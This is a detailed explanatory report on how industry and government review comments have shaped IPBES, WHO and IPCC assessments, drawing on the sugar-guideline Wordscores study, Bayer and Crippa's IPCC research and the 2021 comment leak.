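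IPBES says that it chose these people as individual experts and that they do not represent any organisation. According to the list, TotalEnergies, Solvay, Crédit Agricole and Tata Steel nominated their own employees. The British and Swiss governments nominated the BP, Lloyds and Robeco authors, so the rule that 80% of experts should be government nominees does little to limit the number of company staff.

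This practice had already caused a public dispute over IPBES's first thematic assessment, on pollinators. Its authors included Christian Maus of Bayer and Helen Thompson of Syngenta, which both made neonicotinoids, the insecticides at the centre of the debate over bee declines. In December 2014, while the team was still writing, Axel Hochkirch, Philip McGowan and Jeroen van der Sluijs published a letter in *Nature*, *Biodiversity reports need author rules*. They argued that the presence of industry employees put the report's credibility at risk, and that people funded by companies with a stake in the findings should not hold leading author roles.

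IPBES defended the appointments in the same journal a month later, arguing that it selects authors for their expertise and has procedures to deal with conflicts of interest. Governments adopted a formal conflict-of-interest policy that same month.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Companies hold much of the data on how their own products behave, and a toxicologist who has run field trials for a manufacturer may know its products' weaknesses better than anyone. But an author helps decide which studies to include and how to weigh them before any reviewer sees the draft. The critics also worried about how the report would look, a concern that expertise could not resolve.

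The summary that governments approved in February 2016 reported evidence that neonicotinoids harm the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators at real field exposures, and called the evidence on managed honeybee colonies conflicting. The second finding need not reflect an industry author's influence, because field studies of honeybees had produced mixed results, and the first finding was unfavorable to manufacturers. Outsiders cannot settle the question by comparing texts, because review comments are published but there is no public record of what authors say in drafting meetings.

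IPBES evidently didn't accept the critics' rule, since it appointed company staff to the business assessment nearly a decade later. The case for including them is stronger there, because the authors had to judge which measurement methods companies can use. But the conflict of interest is also more direct, because the same authors were assessing what companies ought to do.

### What the midterm review recommends

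In 2025 a panel of outside experts reviewed how IPBES works, drawing on 195 survey responses and on interviews and group discussions with more than 110 people. Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025) report in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* that 73% of all respondents rated the external review of drafts effective, but only 56% of the authors and fellows closely involved in assessments did. People mentioned a lack of time to work the comments in properly, a problem Edwards also remembers from the IPCC.

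The panel also found that the published comment files are hard to find and use. As a result, reviewers often don't know how their comments were handled, and some submit them again in the next round or raise them at the Plenary. IPBES's totals may therefore include repeats, and a high comment volume may partly reflect poor feedback to reviewers. The panel heard concerns that the fast-track procedure compresses timetables and allows fewer chances for outside review, and it recommended a fuller study of the procedure now that the business assessment is finished.

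Only one of the panel's 35 summary recommendations mentions the private sector. In it, the panel advised IPBES, which depends on a small number of donor governments, to seek financial contributions from companies as well, with clear safeguards to protect scientific independence and prevent conflicts of interest.

The need for money has grown since then. The United States, a founding member, has announced that it will leave, and the chair of IPBES told delegates in Manchester that the platform must raise $2.5 million a year to close its budget gap. Ghana, speaking for the African states, urged businesses to contribute. In the same statement it complained that the assessment's examples did not reflect the realities of African businesses and that too few African experts had taken part, according to a daily report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). These two points are somewhat in tension,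 since the companies best able to donate are mostly large ones based outside Africa.

Governments then formally invited the private sector, among others, to support IPBES, and asked its officers to take the panel's financial recommendations into account. The governments expect a costed plan for carrying out the panel's recommendations at their next session, in the second half of 2027.

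## What have industry comments changed in WHO guidelines?

WHO seems to be the only one of the three bodies with a published study of what business comments changed, and that study covers its sugar guideline. In March 2015 WHO recommended that adults and children get less than 10% of their energy from free sugars, and suggested going below 5%. Free sugars are those that manufacturers, cooks and consumers add to food, plus the sugars in honey, syrups and fruit juice. Sugar producers and food companies had objected to the draft a year earlier. Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence*, used software to compare the draft, the final text and the comments from both sides, and found that the guideline had barely moved towards the industry's position.

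WHO did keep both limits. But the software's scores are weak evidence either way, and WHO's published answers to the comments show a change that the researchers overlooked, which sugar companies probably prompted.

### How WHO writes a guideline

According to WHO's handbook for guideline development, the process starts when a government, a WHO country office or another public or private body asks for guidance. If the responsible WHO department agrees that a guideline is needed, it forms a steering group of WHO staff, who draft the scope. The staff and outside experts then turn the scope into questions that research can answer. Each question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, do children who eat less free sugar have less tooth decay than children who eat more?

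For the sugar guideline, the experts chose two outcomes, weight gain and tooth decay. Several commenters on the draft in 2014 wanted WHO to cover diabetes and heart disease too. The evidence reviews were finished by then, and in reply WHO explained the original choice and suggested further research.

The Guidelines Review Committee, a group of about 30 people, has to approve both the plan, before work starts, and the final text. It leaves the science to others. Once it approves the plan, a research team carries out systematic reviews, searching for every study that meets criteria set in advance and assessing the results together. The reviews for the sugars guideline started from about 17,300 articles on weight and 6,000 on tooth decay.

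The guideline development group, usually 10 to 20 outside experts, reads the reviews and agrees on the recommendations. WHO did not invite company representatives to join the sugars group. The steering group writes the text and sends it to external peer reviewers, who look for errors and missing information. WHO staff then consider the reviewers' comments and revise the draft, and the development group approves the result before it goes back to the committee. The process usually takes nine months to two years.

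Neither the handbook's table of steps nor the shorter list in slides by WHO (2024) includes a public consultation, but the nutrition department held two for the sugars guideline. In the first, it asked for comments on the scope and the research questions. In the second, it published the draft and took comments from 5 to 31 March 2014. WHO required everyone who commented to declare their interests, and ran the peer review over the same period (WHO, 2014). Commenters had less than four weeks, about half of what the IPCC and IPBES allow, and Stuckler's team thought WHO should give them longer.

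### How GRADE rates evidence

WHO rates evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, reviewers rate the available studies together as high, moderate, low or very low quality. The WHO sugars guideline defines "high" as great confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" as meaning that the true effect is probably substantially different. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and may raise it if, for example, the effect is large or grows with the dose.

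The development group separately decides how strongly to recommend something. The factors WHO lists include the quality of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, people's values and preferences, and the resources needed. Governments can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations. A conditional recommendation means the experts are less sure that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, and each country should debate it before adopting it.

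The 10% limit is based on studies of children, who had less tooth decay when free sugars made up under 10% of their energy intake. The experts rated this evidence moderate in quality and made the recommendation strong. The 5% limit is based on three ecological studies that compared changes in Japan's national sugar supply with tooth decay in Japanese children around the time of the Second World War. Ecological studies compare averages for whole populations and cannot show how much sugar any particular child ate. The experts rated this evidence very low in quality and made the recommendation conditional. They justified the limit partly by arguing that tooth decay builds up over a lifetime, so even a small reduction in childhood matters later.

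Even if a company proves that the evidence for the 5% limit is weak, it has not shown that WHO should drop the limit, because the experts took that weakness into account when they made the recommendation conditional.

### What the companies argued

Most of the industry submissions criticised the evidence. CEFS (2014), the European sugar manufacturers' association, said that guidelines should rest only on "strong, convincing scientific evidence". The World Sugar Research Organisation argued that other factors were certain to distort studies of tooth decay, and quoted WHO's handbook to argue that insufficient evidence can mean making no recommendation. Sugar Nutrition UK complained that WHO was breaking its own rules by basing a limit on "very low quality" data.

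Some of this criticism was reasonable. The Japanese studies date from before fluoride toothpaste was common, and from a population living through a war and its aftermath. WHO accepted that such factors may lower confidence in the results, but replied that it often makes conditional recommendations from weak evidence when the subject is important for public health. If WHO had adopted CEFS's standard, it could have said little about diet, since nobody can assign children to high-sugar and low-sugar diets for twenty years and compare their tooth decay.

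Other submissions tried to move the discussion away from sugar. Four of the seven industry submissions that Stuckler and colleagues studied mentioned physical activity, compared with one from a public health group. The World Sugar Research Organisation stressed that fluoride protects teeth. Several companies and associations objected that the body cannot tell "free" sugars from those naturally present in food, and some warned that people who cut down on sugar might eat more fat. Stuckler and colleagues compare these arguments to those of the tobacco and alcohol industries, which they describe as promoting doubt to protect the status quo. That may describe the companies' motives well, but a given objection could still be right.

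Nestlé, by contrast, supported limiting free sugars to 10% of energy intake and pointed to its plans to reduce the sugar in children's cereals.

### Turning the comments into scores

The researchers wanted to know whether WHO's text had moved towards these submissions between the draft and the final version. They collected submissions that organisations had put online themselves, seven from bodies linked to the sugar industry and nine from public health groups. (Their abstract counts ten public health organisations, but the table of results lists nine. The tenth seems to be WHO itself.)

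They used Wordscores, a program that political scientists developed to place party manifestos on a left-right scale. It scores a text based on how often each word appears, in the following steps.

1. The researchers strip out names, headers and citations. They reduce words to their roots and delete numbers, symbols and very common words such as "the".
2. They choose reference texts to mark the two ends of the scale. Submissions from the World Sugar Research Organisation and Nestlé represented the industry. Submissions from the European Public Health Alliance and Wemos, a Dutch campaign group, represented public health.
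3. The program gives each word a score according to which reference texts use it most.
4. It scores every other document by averaging the scores of its words, counting each word as often as it appears.

Suppose there are two reference texts, an industry text scored 0 and a public health text scored 1. If "fluoride" makes up 2% of the industry text and 0.5% of the other, a reader who meets the word has an 80% chance of reading the industry text, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The word's score is therefore (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2. A word equally common in both texts scores 0.5. If "fluoride" makes up 10% of a new document and the other words all score 0.5, the document scores (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.47.

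This document talks about fluoride constantly and still ends up close to the middle, because the neutral words dominate. To correct for that, the researchers applied a standard adjustment called the Martin–Vanberg transformation, which spreads the scores out. They then rescaled the results so that the lowest document gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

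Nestlé had the lowest transformed score, −0.23, and the European Public Health Alliance the highest, 2.04. WHO's draft scored 0.34 and its final text 0.32, so the calculation is:

- draft: (0.34 + 0.23) / (2.04 + 0.23) = 0.57 / 2.27 = 0.25
- final: (0.32 + 0.23) / (2.04 + 0.23) = 0.55 / 2.27 = 0.24

(The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction in the denominator the wrong way round, but the published scores follow this version.) The guideline moved towards the industry by one hundredth of the scale. These are all the results, from the most industry-like text to the least:

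| Text | Side | Transformed score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé | Industry (reference) | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Centre for Science in the Public Interest | Public health | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| World Sugar Research Organisation | Industry (reference) | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| International Baby Food Action Network | Public health | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| World Dental Federation | Public health | 0.14 | 0.16 |
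| Wirtschaftliche Vereinigung Zucker (Germany) | Industry | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sugar Nutrition UK | Industry | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Kenniscentrum suiker & voeding (Netherlands) | Industry | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| BEUC (European consumer organisation) | Public health | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| International Food & Beverage Alliance | Industry | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| El Poder del Consumidor (Mexico) | Public health | 0.30 | 0.23 |
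| World Obesity Federation | Public health | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| **WHO final guideline** | | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| **WHO draft guideline** | | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Food Industry Asia | Industry | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom Health Forum | Public health | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Wemos | Public health (reference) | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| European Public Health Alliance | Public health (reference) | 2.04 | 1.00 |

### Do the scores measure anything?

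The difference between the draft and the final text is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for the transformed score is 0.30 to 0.37 for the draft and 0.29 to 0.35 for the final text, and each score lies inside the other's interval. Stuckler and colleagues reasonably interpreted this as little change and concluded that the process appeared relatively resistant to industry influence at the consultation stage.

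That conclusion follows only if the scale can tell the two sides apart, and it largely cannot. The Centre for Science in the Public Interest, an American campaign group, scored closer to the industry end than every industry body except Nestlé. It was also the only public health group that mentioned physical activity, and its vocabulary may have overlapped with the industry's because it was answering the industry's arguments. The International Baby Food Action Network and the World Dental Federation also scored closer to the industry end than five of the seven industry submissions.

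The four reference texts have extreme scores partly because the researchers used them to define the scale. Without them, the five remaining industry submissions and the seven remaining public health submissions both average 0.20. If the scale cannot separate sugar producers from people campaigning against sugar, a guideline could keep the same score and still change in ways that matter to both groups.

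Using Nestlé's submission as a reference text made this worse. Nestlé supported the 10% limit, so the company closest to agreeing with WHO marked the industry end of the scale. The researchers repeated the analysis with all the submissions as reference texts, and the main results held. The Centre for Science in the Public Interest then moved towards the public health end, but that was to be expected because the researchers had labelled its words as public health words. Using every submission as a reference text also left no independent ones on which to test the scale.

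The scores also don't reflect changes to numbers, because the researchers deleted numbers before counting. A final text that had replaced the 5% limit with 15% would have received the same score. The guideline itself is better evidence than the scores, and it shows that WHO kept both limits.

This evidence covers only one stage, the comments on the draft. The draft already reflected the scope, the reviews and the experts' discussions, and the researchers say they could not study industry influence on those earlier steps. They suggest that future research look at the earlier consultation, in which companies could have commented on which questions WHO should ask.

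The study's sample of seven was also small. WHO's published list of commenters has about 170 entries, 54 of them under the private sector. Four of those are from the Ferrero confectionery group. The number of industry commenters is higher than 54, because WHO filed Sugar Nutrition UK and the Dutch sugar centre under nongovernmental organisations, and the Florida Department of Citrus under government agencies. The Sugar Association, which had threatened WHO's American funding over WHO's 2003 report on diet, also commented in 2014 but is not in the study's sample.

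### "Low quality": a concession or a correction?

The researchers linked the small shift in score to changes in how WHO described the evidence. "Low" appeared 9 times in the draft and 22 times in the final text, "moderate" rose from 4 to 15, and "quality" from 16 to 30. The text grew by about 14%, which explains only a small part of these increases. WHO described the 5% limit as based on ecological studies in the draft, and on "very low quality evidence from ecological studies" in the final text.

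The experts had made these ratings before the companies saw the draft, so they were not a response to industry comments on it, although the companies had been saying for a year that the evidence was weak. In its *Review of WHO "Draft guidelines on free sugars released for public consultation"* (2014), the Canadian Sugar Institute, an industry body, copied the ratings from the draft's annex, which rated the evidence moderate for the 10% limit and very low for the 5% limit. The Institute complained that the guideline itself failed to reflect how weak the evidence was.

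After the consultation, WHO put its existing evidence ratings next to the recommendations, where busy officials would see them, but did not lower the ratings. GRADE required the experts to make and report the ratings, which the annex already did. WHO chose to repeat them in the summary, and the industry may have influenced that choice. Other people had also asked WHO to explain more clearly how strong and conditional recommendations differ, and one of them worried that readers would give all the recommendations equal weight.

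The change was probably a correction, whoever prompted it. A minister who reads only the summary now learns, correctly, that the 5% limit has weaker evidence behind it than the 10% limit. The edit also helped the 10% limit by showing that its evidence is of moderate quality. Stuckler's team itself advised WHO to be more explicit about the quality of evidence from the start, so it is hard to see the added labels as a shift towards the industry.

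A program that counts words cannot distinguish between their meanings, so some of the extra uses of "low" may have nothing to do with evidence. After the consultation, WHO updated the background section with new figures on deaths from chronic disease, and the final version of that passage refers to "low- and middle-income countries".

Industry comments may have had more effect in preventing a stronger 5% limit than in changing the guidelines. BEUC (2014) asked WHO to make the limit a strong recommendation, and another commenter supported this by citing Nigerians in the 1960s who ate little sugar and had almost no tooth decay. Industry bodies wanted WHO to drop the limit. WHO kept it as a conditional recommendation. The industry's objections could have contributed to that decision, but the evidence's very low rating was a sufficient reason on its own, and WHO gave the quality of the evidence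 as one of its grounds.

### What WHO's answers reveal

WHO also published its answers to the comments in a document of more than 60 pages. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, it summarised the comments and did not say who sent each one or how many people made the same point. A request from forty companies may therefore appear as a single row, so commenters have little reason to send copies. Researchers also cannot use the document alone to compare how WHO treated companies and universities.

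Some submissions are public, however, and can be matched with WHO's answers. The clearest match concerns safety. According to the Canadian Sugar Institute's review, the draft stated that "no harm is associated" with getting less than 5% of energy from free sugars. The Institute and the World Sugar Research Organisation both objected that neither of WHO's systematic reviews supported this. WHO included the point in its summary of the comments and answered that it had found no reports of harm and had reworded the remark "to accurately reflect the assessment". The remark in the final guideline is that WHO identified no evidence for harm.

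WHO's change to this statement is the best-documented effect of industry comments on the guideline, although Stuckler and colleagues wrote that WHO had kept the original. At least two industry bodies asked WHO to support the claim or drop it, and WHO weakened it, giving the objection as its reason. Other commenters might have raised the same objection. The new wording is more accurate, because failing to find reports of harm is different from showing that there is none, but it is slightly less reassuring to a government considering the 5% limit.

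WHO made a similar edit to a remark about the sugars in whole fruit, changing "no evidence" of adverse effects to "no reported evidence". Another change went slightly against the industry's interests. The draft recommended that free sugars "not exceed" 10% of energy, and WHO changed this to "less than" 10% after a commenter pointed out that existing guidance used that wording.

Comments from companies with narrower interests mostly changed nothing. One commenter asked WHO to treat the sugar added to soy drinks like the sugar naturally present in milk. WHO refused, because added sugar is free sugar by definition. It does not identify the sender, but the European soy food manufacturers' association is on its list of commenters. Objections to including fruit juice in the definition also failed, as did a warning that the 5% limit would leave little room for chocolate milk and sweetened yogurt.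 WHO replied that people can buy milk products without added sugar. Comments on dried fruit were more successful. WHO confirmed that its definition of free sugars excludes dried fruit, but said it might reconsider this in a future update.

WHO's answers to comments often don't show whether the comments changed anything. It answered dozens of them, from both sides, with only "Comment noted". In response to several comments that sugar causes weight gain only through extra calories, WHO pointed to the guideline's statement that excess weight from free sugars "results from excess energy intake". Beverage companies would welcome that statement, and it is consistent with the trials, which found no effect on weight when researchers held total calories constant. But WHO's answer doesn't make clear whether the statement was new or already in the draft.

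### Arguments in other consultations

In 2017 WHO consulted on a draft voluntary tool to help governments manage conflicts of interest in nutrition policy. It set out six steps for officials to follow when deciding whether to work with a company or other outside body, and advised against involving companies in developing policy. Ralston and colleagues analysed the submissions, and Fooks and Godziewski (2020) discuss their findings in *The World Health Organization, Corporate Power, and the Prevention and Management*.

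Every commercial body that commented was highly critical. Food Industry Asia, whose comments on sugar were also in Stuckler's sample, warned against shutting the private sector out of policy discussions. It proposed partnerships between companies, governments and academics, and gave industry standards for marketing to children as an example. Others called the tool unworkable or too time-consuming.

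Several industry commenters tried to change what "conflict of interest" means. Some wanted to limit the term to individuals, which would have excluded the conflict between a company's sales and a government's health goals. The International Dairy Federation instead broadened it, listing many more sources of bias, including political and philosophical ones and a history of unpaid advisory work. Fooks and Godziewski point out that if everyone has conflicts of interest, nobody can avoid them, and the only remedy left is disclosure, which commercial bodies preferred.

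The dairy federation had a point, since an unpaid adviser can be as attached to a theory as a paid one is to a client. But the direction of a company's financial interest is predictable, and it usually has far more money behind it. Fooks and Godziewski are not neutral either, since they want governments to break up the largest food companies and treat the industry's talk of partnership as a way to avoid regulation.

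The industry also seems to have asked for stronger evidence for some proposals than for others. In 2014 sugar producers wanted WHO to act only on strong evidence. In 2017 Food Industry Asia called partnerships cost-effective and recommended voluntary marketing standards, although Fooks and Godziewski cite several studies that found such standards to be severely limited.

None of this shows what the comments changed. Ralston and colleagues studied the arguments in the comments. The tool was still a draft when Fooks and Godziewski wrote in 2020, so they had no final version to compare it with.

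Between 2023 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of a WHO guideline consultation. The closest recent work, *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions*, covers two Scottish government consultations on such restrictions. It found that companies relied on anecdotes, customer feedback and unsupported claims. Mackie's of Scotland, for example, asserted without giving evidence that the restrictions would miss about 75% of the food contributing to obesity. Such claims would be easier to dismiss in a WHO guideline, where the development group works from systematic reviews. The Canadian Sugar Institute's review of the sugars draft was more effective because it quoted the annex accurately and identified a sentence that the evidence did not support.

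WHO could make such research easier by requiring staff to publish each comment with its sender and the response to it. Researchers would then no longer have to infer influence from word counts. The requirement could go in the next edition of the handbook, whose main text dates from 2014. According to WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page, an update was in preparation in 2025.

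## Do government comments change the text, and whose interests do they carry?

Sugar producers could only ask WHO to change its guideline, but the IPCC's member governments must agree to every sentence in a Summary for Policymakers. A company that wants a sentence removed may therefore get further by persuading one government than by sending many comments of its own.

Governments change these summaries a great deal. Most of the changes that researchers have traced add explanations and examples, but on a few subjects governments have removed whole figures. There is also some evidence that authors accept comments more readily from the government of the country where they work.

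### Written comments and the approval session

Authors may reject the written comments that governments send on drafts. They have less freedom at the approval session, where a delegation that keeps objecting can hold up a sentence until the others accept a compromise or drop the sentence. The scientists who lead the working group propose new wording during the session. The wording has to match the chapters, which makes it hard for a government to add an unsupported claim but does much less to stop governments from leaving out a supported one.

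### How much do the summaries change?

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, studied the eight summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. They compared the draft governments received for their last written comments with the text governments approved. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the Fifth Assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 to 10,518 words.

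For the Fifth Assessment's impacts volume, the researchers also had the version that the authors prepared between the written comments and the session. They counted 886 revisions to this summary, of which the authors made 598 (67.5%) before the session. The 288 revisions made at the session added more words on average and accounted for 46% of the extra length.

The team gave each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. These are the main ones, as shares of all the purposes at each stage:

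| Purpose of the revision | Before the session | At the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Once delegates were in the room, changes were more often meant to make the text useful to officials, for instance by adding examples that interested them. Changes in the degree of qualification, which would probably include changing "reduces" to "may reduce", were uncommon at both stages.

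These figures come from people with a stake in the process. Field, who co-chaired the working group, was one of the four researchers, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the reasons for each change. Outsiders lack that knowledge, but someone who agreed to a change may later remember the most respectable reason for it. The categories also don't show whether a change strengthened or weakened a finding, so a revision made for clarity could still have weakened one. And authors would have made some of the 598 earlier revisions during normal editing, without any comments.

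Sensitive passages usually got longer. In the 2013 physical science summary, the text on the "hiatus", a period of slower surface warming that the press had covered heavily, grew from 54 words to 128, and the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 to 275. The cumulative emissions text supports the idea of a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the passage at the session, and governments reportedly approved it last, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered IPCC reports. Review comments and rumours had warned the chapter's authors of the resistance, so they made sure beforehand that each sentence had support. In this case, comments from opposing governments may have made the finding harder to remove.

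Other passages shrank. In most of the eight summaries, authors and governments deleted fewer than 18 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 33 per 100 in the Fifth Assessment's mitigation summary and 47 in the Fourth Assessment's impacts summary, and participants described both sessions as unusually tense. The mitigation summary's section on international cooperation fell from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or income group. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, think governments resisted such groupings because they feared a precedent for obligations to cut emissions or pay.

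The subject alone does not decide the outcome. Governments deleted a box from the Fifth Assessment's Synthesis Report about Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Earlier they had approved a box on the same subject in the impacts summary, which grew by a third. Mach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the chairs manage a session. (Field had co-chaired the successful one.)

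Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. But according to *Governmental Approval*, a book chapter on the practice, governments can also use it to make reports less relevant to policy. The lost emissions figures are an example, since a minister who wanted to know which groups of countries emit the most had to look in the chapters.

Other evidence suggests that the IPCC's findings do not generally become milder on their way to the public. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. At both stages they studied, the wording moved on average towards the more severe end of its source while staying within the IPCC's accepted ranges. Governments may still have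 weakened the few sentences about oil or beef that mattered most to them.

### Which governments comment most, and on what?

Bayer and Crippa studied which governments try to change a summary. They started with all 4,954 written comments on the final draft of the Sixth Assessment's mitigation summary, about 115 for each of its 43 pages. They excluded comments from the European Union and comments they could not tie to a passage, then matched the remaining 4,347, from 42 governments, to 40 passages of the draft.

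The researchers measured each country's interest in oil by its oil wealth per person. Countries with more oil wealth sent more comments, even after allowing for factors such as GDP, scientific output and delegation size. In the simplest version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth was associated with 1.24 more comments per passage (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 2.15), compared with an average of about four.

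Predictions for individual countries are much less reliable. The model predicts 12.73 comments per passage from Saudi Arabia, with an interval from 5.5 to 29. In a slightly smaller set of comments that the same researchers analysed later, Saudi Arabia sent 202, or about five per passage. The United States sent the most comments in that set, with 540, followed by France with 393 and the United Kingdom with 381. These three countries have oil companies, but they also have large ministries with the staff to read drafts.

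Other interests also affected which passages governments commented on. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on passages about carbon capture and storage (CCS), which means trapping carbon dioxide from factories and power stations and burying it. Countries with large farming sectors were more likely to comment on passages about agriculture and land use. In both cases, having a sector one standard deviation larger than average raised the probability of a comment by about 40 percentage points. Countries that eat a lot of beef were about 15 points more likely to comment on land-use passages. Small island states also seemed about 15 points more likely to comment on CCS, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

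The design has two main limits. It includes only governments that sent at least one comment, so it cannot explain why most IPCC members sent none. And a lobbyist would comment on subjects that matter at home, but so would a conscientious reviewer who knows those subjects best. The researchers accept this, and say that some governments want the report to reflect local conditions while others want to obstruct it.

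Two governments responded differently to a draft sentence stating that reaching net zero emissions in industry would require, among other things, "employing CCS for remaining CO2". Norway, a large oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete "for remaining CO2". Without that phrase, CCS would no longer sound like a last resort. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for a note on the possible drawbacks of CCS.

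### Whose comments do authors accept?

The same two researchers then looked at what happened to the comments. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) tested whether authors favour the government of the country where they work. They removed editorial comments, comments from the European Union, and comments that made several points or covered several passages, which left 3,646.

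Research assistants compared the draft with the authors' revised version and recorded whether the authors had accepted each comment. They counted a comment as accepted if any change addressed it "in language or in spirit", which is a generous standard. Authors accepted 31% of the comments. They deleted text after 8% of them.

The researchers then identified who had handled each comment. Every statement in an IPCC summary ends with references to the chapters behind it, so they could trace a comment to a passage, the passage to its chapters and the chapters to their authors. In one comment, the US government asked why solar power had a much smaller share of electricity than wind when the two had similar capacity. The passage relied on two chapters with 24 authors, four of whom worked in the United States. The authors added that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar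 panels of the same capacity. This counts as an accepted comment from a government with authors on the team, and the change plainly improved the report.

American comments might do better than average simply because the United States has more staff to write them, or because they are in fluent English. The researchers therefore compared each country's comments across passages, testing whether British comments, for example, did better on passages with many British authors than on passages with few, after allowing for how often authors changed each passage.

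The probability that a government comment was accepted rose by 0.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of the writing team made up of academics working in the commenting country. British academics made up 12% of the team behind one passage on energy demand, which would raise a British comment's chance of acceptance by about nine points. In the most extreme cases, where about a third of the team came from the commenting country, the predicted probability was 0.63, compared with 0.43 when nobody did. Both levels are well above the 31% average, so the 20-point gap is more informative than either level. The probability of a deletion also rose, from 0.04 to 0.08, but this result was weaker and lost statistical significance in one of the alternative models.

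Crippa and Bayer argue that academics have career reasons to please their own government, which may appoint them to commissions or fund the research areas that an IPCC report highlights. They do not think that governments put direct pressure on authors. They note in support that the effect was strongest among academics and weak among authors from ministries, companies and other organisations. But the estimate for the second group was 0.5 points, not far below the 0.7 for academics, and it was uncertain because there were few such authors. The data therefore hardly rule out the same effect among government employees.

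Expertise could also explain the pattern. A country with many energy researchers will tend to have more authors in the energy chapter, and its government can ask those authors' colleagues for help with its comments on energy. Those comments would be better than the same government's comments on forestry, and authors would rightly accept more of them. Comparing each country with itself does not control for expertise, because a country's expertise varies by subject. The researchers controlled for the length, readability and technical vocabulary of comments, but none of these measures whether a comment was correct.

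The researchers also surveyed IPCC authors, and 225 of the 1,201 invited responded. About a quarter said they joined partly to build a track record for future appointments, and two-thirds thought that IPCC reports affect national research priorities. These answers make the career explanation plausible, but they don't show that anyone accepted a comment for that reason.

An experiment within the survey tested the effect more directly. Authors saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and decided whether to change the text. The researchers randomly varied whether the comment came from the author's own country. Authors did not accept more comments from home, which is evidence against national loyalty influencing their decisions. The estimates were slightly negative, and among the 19 participants from outside research, acceptance was about 18 points lower for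 comments from home.

The experiment had 167 participants, and Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 to detect a modest effect. They suggest that participants behaved differently from real authors, who decide in teams, because each participant's decision was visibly their own and they had no underlying report to justify it. That may be right, but Crippa and Bayer acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The link between nationality and acceptance is fairly well supported for this one report, but the reason for it is still uncertain.

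Agreement among governments may matter too. *Governments as Reviewers in International Cooperation*, a conference abstract by Bayer and Crippa, reports that report authors were more likely to make a change when governments' comments on a sentence agreed, and had more discretion when the comments conflicted. Norway and Saint Lucia asked for opposite things, and the report authors did not make Norway's change. The abstract gives no effect sizes. Bayer and Crippa also infer which governments agree partly from the characteristics of their countries, which is less reliable than reading what each government asked for.

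### What the 2021 leak revealed

Tens of thousands of review comments on the second-order draft of the mitigation volume leaked in October 2021, days before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They came from governments, companies, academics and others. *Leaked documents reveal the fossil fuel and meat producing countries lobbying against* (2021), an article by Greenpeace's investigative journalism team Unearthed, quoted many of the requested changes, and the BBC also covered the leak.

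An adviser to Saudi Arabia's petroleum minister wanted the authors to omit a statement that energy policy should focus on moving to zero-carbon sources and phasing out all fossil fuels. He also wanted them to cut phrases such as "the need for urgent and accelerated mitigation actions at all scales". OPEC, the association of oil-exporting countries, asked them to delete an estimate that about 30% of oil, 50% of gas and 80% of coal reserves must stay in the ground to keep warming within 2°C. Japan objected to a paragraph on how soon coal and gas power stations would have to close.

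Australia asked to delete a passage on how campaigns by oil and coal companies had weakened climate policy there and in the United States. An Australian official called the passage a "political viewpoint made to seem factual", although the draft cited seven academic works for it. Brazil and Argentina wanted to delete statements that eating less meat and more plants would cut emissions. Argentina also objected to mentions of taxes on red meat and of the Meatless Monday campaign. Some wealthy countries questioned paying more to help poorer ones adopt green technologies, according to Arise News' *Document Leak Reveals Nations Lobbying to Change Key Climate Report*, which republished the BBC's story.

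Unearthed went through thousands of the government comments and judged that most were constructive attempts to improve the text, although Greenpeace, which runs Unearthed, campaigns against fossil fuels and had reason to emphasise the obstructive ones. Comments from countries with an obvious interest could still be reasonable. Uruguay, a beef exporter, asked the authors not to generalise about livestock because extensive grazing can benefit soil and biodiversity. Other comments asked the authors to delete well-supported findings without offering evidence against them.

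The IPCC replied to the story that its processes were "designed to guard against lobbying – from all quarters". It pointed to balanced author teams, a review open to everyone and decisions by consensus. Climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré told the BBC that scientists were under "absolutely no pressure" to accept comments, and that the reports would not include lobbying that the science did not justify, according to City A.M.'s *Countries are lobbying to change climate report ahead of COP26*. Australia denied lobbying, according to SBS News' *Australia rejects leaked claims it lobbied to change major UN climate report*.

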